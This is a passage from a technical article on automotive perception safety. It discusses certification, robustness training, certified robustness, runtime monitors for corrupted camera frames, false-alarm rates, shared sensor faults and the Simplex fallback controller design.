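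These are the suppliers' own accounts, and ASIL B is two levels below what the driverless emergency brake needs. Red Hat's certificate also covers the operating system as a separate element, not as part of a particular vehicle. The car maker has to satisfy the certificate's assumptions of use, and the certificate covers only named hardware, starting with one Renesas chip. Certifying the operating system doesn't certify an image library installed on it.

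One design that fits this evidence verifies and preprocesses each frame in the safety-critical compartment, attaches a new checksum to the resulting array, and verifies the array again just before the network runs under Linux. A fault in Linux can still delay or damage the array, but a check will usually detect it. But preprocessing for several cameras may be too slow without the graphics processor, which is often assigned to Linux.

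Updates add recurring work. Red Hat's *Functional safety and continuous certification on Linux* describes repeated recertification as slow and expensive for car makers, and proposes making certification part of the update process, but says this takes significant engineering effort and may require changes to how companies certify products under ISO 26262. Until such a process exists, a manufacturer that receives a security fix for its decoder must choose between installing it quickly and first repeating the comparison with the training pipeline. An automated comparison makes that choice easier because it can run overnight on stored images.

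## Detecting bad inputs and limiting their consequences

Some corrupted frames will pass every check on the data path. The consequences then depend on how well the network tolerates the error, whether a monitor detects it, and what the vehicle does if neither helps.

### Training a network to tolerate corruption

Developers can add noise, blur or brightness changes to some of the training images and keep the original labels. Training then favours weights that give the right answer with or without the corruption, but doesn't guarantee that the network will. Developers can measure its accuracy on the corruptions in the test set, but its accuracy on an untested corruption may be quite different. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (Kees, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026) adds that the method only works up to a certain size of error and makes the network somewhat worse on clean images.

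Training a network on corrupted inputs can stop it from using information it needs. If developers shuffle the colour channels at random during training, a later swap of red and blue will do less harm. But the network can then no longer rely on the difference between red and blue, which may be what distinguishes a brake light from the blue light of a police car. For a fault this specific, correcting the preprocessing code is the better remedy.

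Adversarial training searches for harmful perturbations instead of using ready-made corruptions. At each training step, an algorithm looks for the most harmful perturbation that changes no value by more than a limit ε, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked image. The trained network resists attacks like those used in training, up to ε, but nobody has proved that it would resist a better attack. Adversarial training has a mixed record as a defence against software faults. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, it helped against noise and blur but made severe contrast changes much more harmful. In *SysNoise*, it increased the losses for most kinds of mismatch between training and deployment software.

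### Certified robustness

Certified robustness provides the missing proof. For the linear score discussed earlier, the answer stays "pedestrian" if the score is larger than the most that any attack within ε can subtract from it. For a neural network, a program can pass ranges through the layers instead of single numbers. For example, if a neuron computes u = 2v₁ − v₂, with v₁ = 0.5, v₂ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, then v₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, v₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and u lies between 0.4 and 1.0. If, at the last layer, the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the answer is certified for that image. In deep networks, the calculated ranges often become far wider than the real ones because the calculation ignores that many neurons depend on the same pixels. The program may then fail to certify the answer even if the network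 is robust.

Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and uses the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a fraction p of the copies, with p above one half, the majority answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

σΦ⁻¹(p)

Ford and colleagues used this same formula to predict the distance to the nearest error, but here it gives a guarantee for the majority answer. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p = 99%, the distance is 0.58. The guarantee holds only with a stated confidence because the program has to estimate p from a finite number of copies. Running the network hundreds of times per frame is also hard in a moving car.

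A distance of 0.58 is small compared with the changes most software faults cause. In an image with 224 × 224 × 3 values, it allows every value to change by only 0.38 grey levels. The red-blue swap calculated earlier, with the two channels 30 grey levels apart, has a length of 9,500 grey levels, or about 37 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is 64 times the certified distance. Per-pixel limits have the same problem. If ε is 4 grey levels, the certificate does not cover a swap that changes the red value of a brake light by 160, or a one-pixel shift that turns white into black along the edge of a lane marking.

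A certificate also does not guarantee that the answer is right. If the network misses a pedestrian in the correct frame, the certificate guarantees that it misses the same pedestrian in all similar frames.

Tolerance is the wrong goal for stale frames. If a pedestrian has stepped onto the road since the camera took the picture, the network should give different outputs for the old and current frames, because a network that gave the same output for both would be useless for detecting pedestrians.

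Engineers can test some large faults more directly. There are six possible channel orders and four right-angle rotations, so 24 versions of each test image cover every combination. This doesn't prove anything about new images, but it measures how the network performs under faults that a programmer is likely to cause.

### Checks on the input

Runtime monitors are used to detect problems during operation. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the methods and found that current research does not allow definitive conclusions about how well they work. Researchers evaluate them in different ways and get conflicting results. An earlier study led by Ferreira found that several methods performed poorly despite good results in the original papers.

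The simplest monitors calculate statistics of each image before the network receives it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four is outside its normal range, which covers all but the most extreme values in the training images.

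Dario and colleagues tested it on 2,212 synthetic images and 15 corrupted versions of each, with fog, noise, blur and brightness changes. It was better at rejecting the corrupted images than a monitor of the network's activations, but it also rejected some good ones. Another monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted approach. It couldn't detect any of these corruptions, because they left the position data unchanged.

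Checking each property separately misses unusual combinations. Kees and colleagues describe each image with twelve statistics and train a small neural network, called a normalising flow, to estimate how likely their combination is among the training images. They tested it on six kinds of damage, including one that shifts each row of pixels sideways, which resembles the shear from a row-length mismatch. The likelihood fell for all six, but the test used only five photographs. When they replaced the twelve statistics with features from a trained image classifier, the monitor could not reliably detect any of the six. They think this is because a classifier learns to represent an image's content and to ignore small changes in its quality.

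Statistics of the whole image don't reveal some of the worst preprocessing bugs. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees moves the pixels without changing their values, so brightness, contrast and saturation stay the same. Swapping red and blue doesn't change saturation, which depends only on the largest and smallest of the three colour values. Developers can add checks for such cases. For example, the top of the picture usually contains sky in daytime driving, so the upper rows should on average be bluer than the road below. A few minutes of driving might reveal swapped channels.

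Comparing successive frames can reveal faults that don't affect the statistics of any single frame. Image sensors are noisy, so two real frames are practically never identical, even if the car is standing still. An exact match therefore almost certainly means the software delivered the same frame twice. In a torn frame, the upper and lower parts show different amounts of movement since the previous frame.

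A steady delay is harder to detect because the delayed frames are consistent with one another. The monitor needs a second source, such as a gyroscope. When the car starts to turn, the gyroscope registers it at once, but the picture starts to move sideways six frames later if the stream is 200 ms late. One method in the review by Ferreira and colleagues similarly compares camera images with inertial measurements to check whether the camera is still correctly calibrated. On a straight road at constant speed, however, there is no turn to compare between the gyroscope and the picture.

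### Checks on activations and outputs

An input monitor can't tell how the network will respond, so it may reject an image that the network would have handled well. An activation monitor measures the values inside the network instead. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, designed one that detects both corrupted inputs and flipped memory bits. It works in four steps:

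1. In each chosen layer, it adds up the values in every feature map, which is the grid of values that one filter produces across the image.
2. It sorts these sums and takes eleven quantiles, from the smallest sum through the median to the largest.
3. It compares each quantile with the lowest and highest values recorded for fault-free images.
4. A decision tree, a short series of threshold tests, decides whether there is a fault and of what kind.

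A corrupted image usually shifts many of the sums slightly, while a flipped bit in memory shifts a few of them enormously. The quantiles show both patterns, and very few are needed. For the object detector Yolo, two quantiles from two of its 75 layers worked nearly as well as all 825 quantiles.

Across five networks, these reduced monitors had a precision of 92–97% and a recall of 96–99.5% for faults that changed the network's result. They increased the object detectors' running time by 0.3–1.6%. The increase was larger for the smaller image classifiers, at 10.7% for ResNet-50 and 53.8% for AlexNet.

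The only input faults in this test were noise, blur and reduced contrast, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a rotated image. Geissler and colleagues note that adding up a feature map and taking quantiles gives the same result if the image is rotated. In practice, a rotation may still change the sums, because a filter that responds to vertical edges responds differently when those edges become horizontal.

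Precision also depends on how common faults are in the test, which had about two faulty cases for every normal one. With 96% precision and 98% recall, the monitor therefore raised false alarms on about 8% of the normal cases. In 3,000 cases, for instance, it would detect 1,960 of the 2,000 faults and raise 82 false alarms among the 1,000 normal cases. At that false-alarm rate, most alarms on the road would be false, because nearly all frames there are normal.

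Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, used an even simpler detector, a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of the network's next-to-last-layer activations and its class probabilities, sorted by size. They trained it to separate correctly classified images from four types of error: corrupted images, adversarial examples, images of unfamiliar classes and ordinary misclassifications. The corrupted images had 15 kinds of damage at five strengths and counted as errors only if the network misclassified them.

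Gorbett and Blanchard's detector had an AUROC of 0.973 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, and 0.941 on ImageNet. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct image. A single linear boundary can therefore separate many of the errors caused by accidents and attacks from correct images. Gorbett and Blanchard expect that an attacker could defeat the detector by targeting the activations it uses. This weakness matters less for corrupted inputs, because software faults don't adapt to the detector.

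A detector with an AUROC of 0.941 can still raise many false alarms. If the scores for misclassified and correctly classified images were both normally distributed with the same spread, catching 95% of the errors would mean rejecting about 29% of the correctly classified images.

Other monitors look at the network's output. Some raise an alarm when a detection flickers, for example when a pedestrian vanishes and reappears from one frame to the next. A lasting fault may produce no flicker. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a chip that ran an image classifier under radiation. In one series it classified 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 as birds, although the test set contained no birds. The program kept running, the results arrived at the usual intervals of 23–24 ms, and the system log showed no error. The fault was probably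 inside the chip, though the test does not rule out a corrupted input or output path. In either case, software that checked only whether the classifier was still running would have missed the fault.

*VEDLIoT* (Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues, 2022) describes a project on neural networks in connected devices. The project proposes periodically sending a network's inputs and outputs to a service that runs a second copy of the network. Comparing the two networks' outputs can reveal that the first one ran incorrectly. If the input was already corrupted, both copies will compute the same wrong answer, so the project also plans separate monitors for the input data.

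### False alarms and delay

At 30 frames a second, a monitor checks 108,000 frames an hour. If it raises a false alarm for 0.1% of them, it raises 108 false alarms an hour. At the 8% rate calculated for the activation monitor, it would raise more than 8,000. A car that braked hard each time would endanger the traffic behind it.

The monitor can wait for several consecutive alarms before acting. The table assumes a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a 90% chance of detecting each bad frame, and independent errors across frames.

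| Alarms needed in a row | False alarms | Added delay | Chance that the first bad frames trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 an hour | None | 90% |
| 2 | One in 9 hours | 33 ms | 81% |
| 3 | One in 9,300 hours | 67 ms | 73% |

At 14 m/s, a vehicle travels about 0.9 m during a 67 ms delay. The emergency brake in the earlier example had a quarter of a second to spare, so it could wait for two more frames, but not for ten. Requiring three alarms within five frames is a useful compromise. A single torn frame would never trigger the monitor, and false alarms would occur about once every 1,500 hours. The monitor would detect 99% of lasting faults within their first five frames, adding at most 133 ms of delay.

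These numbers are too optimistic because false alarms come in clusters. Low sun or a dirty tunnel can make every frame look unusual for several seconds. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the 108 alarms an hour form about 54 groups, and a quarter of those groups contain three or more alarms. Requiring three alarms in a row then gives about 14 false alarms an hour instead of one every 9,300 hours.

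A monitor's misses aren't independent either. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) discusses a method by Kaczmarek that uses a monitor's miss rate, false-alarm rate and detection delay to calculate a limit on the risk. The method treats the monitor's errors as random, but the paper objects that an attacker who corrupts the monitor's own inputs can make it fail abruptly rather than at some rate. A systematic software fault can have the same effect without an attacker. A monitor that overlooks swapped channels in one frame will probably overlook them in the next 108,000 too, so repeating the check won't help.

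False alarms do less harm if the response is mild. Kees and colleagues do not reject poor images but make the detector more cautious. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence between 0 and 1 and reports only those above a threshold, which here depends on the likelihood score L of the image statistics:

threshold = ½ tanh(0.15 (L − 33)) + ½, but at most 0.7

The threshold is 0.5 at L = 33 and about 0.05 at L = 23, so at L = 23 the detector reports almost anything that might be a person. On average, the share of pedestrians that a Yolo detector found in each image rose from 42.8% to 47.4%, while its precision fell only from 99.6% to 98.4%.

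The improvement is modest, and a lower threshold can recover only pedestrians that the network had detected with low confidence. A completely corrupted image would make the detector report pedestrians constantly and the car would never move, as Kees and colleagues point out, but somebody would at least notice this failure.

### Different sensors and shared causes

A second sensor can catch errors that a monitor of the camera image misses. In Autoware, lidar data prevented the injected camera errors from reaching the brakes. The review by Ferreira and colleagues describes monitors that compare a network's picture of the road with the shapes measured by lidar, or use a second camera to find missed objects. It also explains that such comparisons work for geometric questions, such as whether something is ahead, but not for purely semantic ones; lidar can't confirm, for example, that a traffic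 light is red.

When two sensors disagree, engineers also have to decide which one to follow. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians and reports a false obstacle once in 100 hours, independently of the other. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses one pedestrian in 10,000 but brakes unnecessarily every 50 hours. If it brakes only when both do, false braking becomes very rare, but the car misses about one pedestrian in 50.

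A second sensor gives less protection if its faults are not independent of the first's. Two sensors can fail together because of anything they share, just as two networks can fail behind one faulty decoder. If each sensor's data is wrong on one journey in 1,000, independent faults would affect both on one journey in a million. If only 5% of each sensor's faults have a cause that affects both, both would be wrong on about 50 journeys in a million. Adding a third sensor with the same shared cause would not lower that rate.

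A camera and a lidar can share more software than their different physics suggests:

| Shared part | Fault that affects both | Possible separation |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | All data seems newer than it is | A second clock to compare with the first |
| Processor time | A busy program delays both streams | Reserved time, or separate computers |
| Calibration file | Both sensors appear to point slightly to the left | Separate files, measured separately |
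| Message software | One bug drops or repeats data from both | A different program for each stream |
| Software update | New errors appear in both on the same day | Updates at different times |

If the clock shared by a moving car's camera and lidar makes old data look current, both sensors will give the same wrong distance to a stationary lorry, and a monitor that compares them will not detect the error.

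### The Simplex design

The last defence should work even if the bad input goes undetected. In the Simplex design, the neural network controls the vehicle while a safety monitor checks that the vehicle is in a safe state. If the state becomes dangerous, a simple controller takes over, whatever the cause.

Nesti and colleagues first tested this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep upright. They calculated the region of angles and speeds from which the simple controller could always recover, and defined an index that is 0 when the pole is upright and at rest and 1 at the edge of the region. The simple controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it falls below 0.1. The gap prevents rapid switching back and forth. When somebody pushed the pole and the network could not steady it, the simple controller recovered it.

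The monitor also switches if the network's result is late. This detects a slow computer, but not a stale frame in a camera-based system, because a network can compute a new result from an old picture. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip to the network took 3.976 ms, just under the 4 ms limit.

Their second test used a small rover in a corridor, where the monitor defined three zones by distance to the nearest obstacle. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the next, and in the innermost zone it stopped the rover until a person confirmed that it could continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms. In another run, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands, and the monitor slowed the rover near the walls so that it still finished the course without a collision.

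The rover's monitor and simple controller use only lidar and run in a separate compartment from the camera software, so a torn, sheared or recoloured camera image can't affect them. The same design could back up the emergency brake. The simple controller would brake, at the latest, when the distance to an obstacle fell to the car's stopping distance. With the same brakes as in the earlier example, that is about 16.5 m at 14 m/s and 47 m at 25 m/s. The controller would need a reliable distance measurement but wouldn't have to recognise a pedestrian.

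Ferreira and colleagues argue that a rule this simple, stopping for everything a laser detects, is too conservative, because the car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A distance rule also gives no warning that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. More generally, they consider it hard to design a simple controller for a vehicle that depends on machine learning to understand its surroundings. Many systems therefore hand control back to a human driver, who may react too slowly, or make an emergency stop, which can be dangerous on a motorway. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) says corrections should interfere as little as possible with normal driving, since always braking to a stop would be a trivial solution.

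The same paper starts from the fact that a proof that a controller is safe no longer holds if it assumes perfect perception and a neural network supplies the data. A simple controller has this problem too if its sensor data is wrong. In the rover, one program reduces the lidar data to three distances, which the monitor, the simple controller and the neural network all use. If that program reported obstacles as twice as far away as they are, all three would be wrong at once. But the program is far smaller than the camera software and its neural network, so engineers can realistically develop it to the highest integrity level, protect its data from end to end and test it thoroughly.
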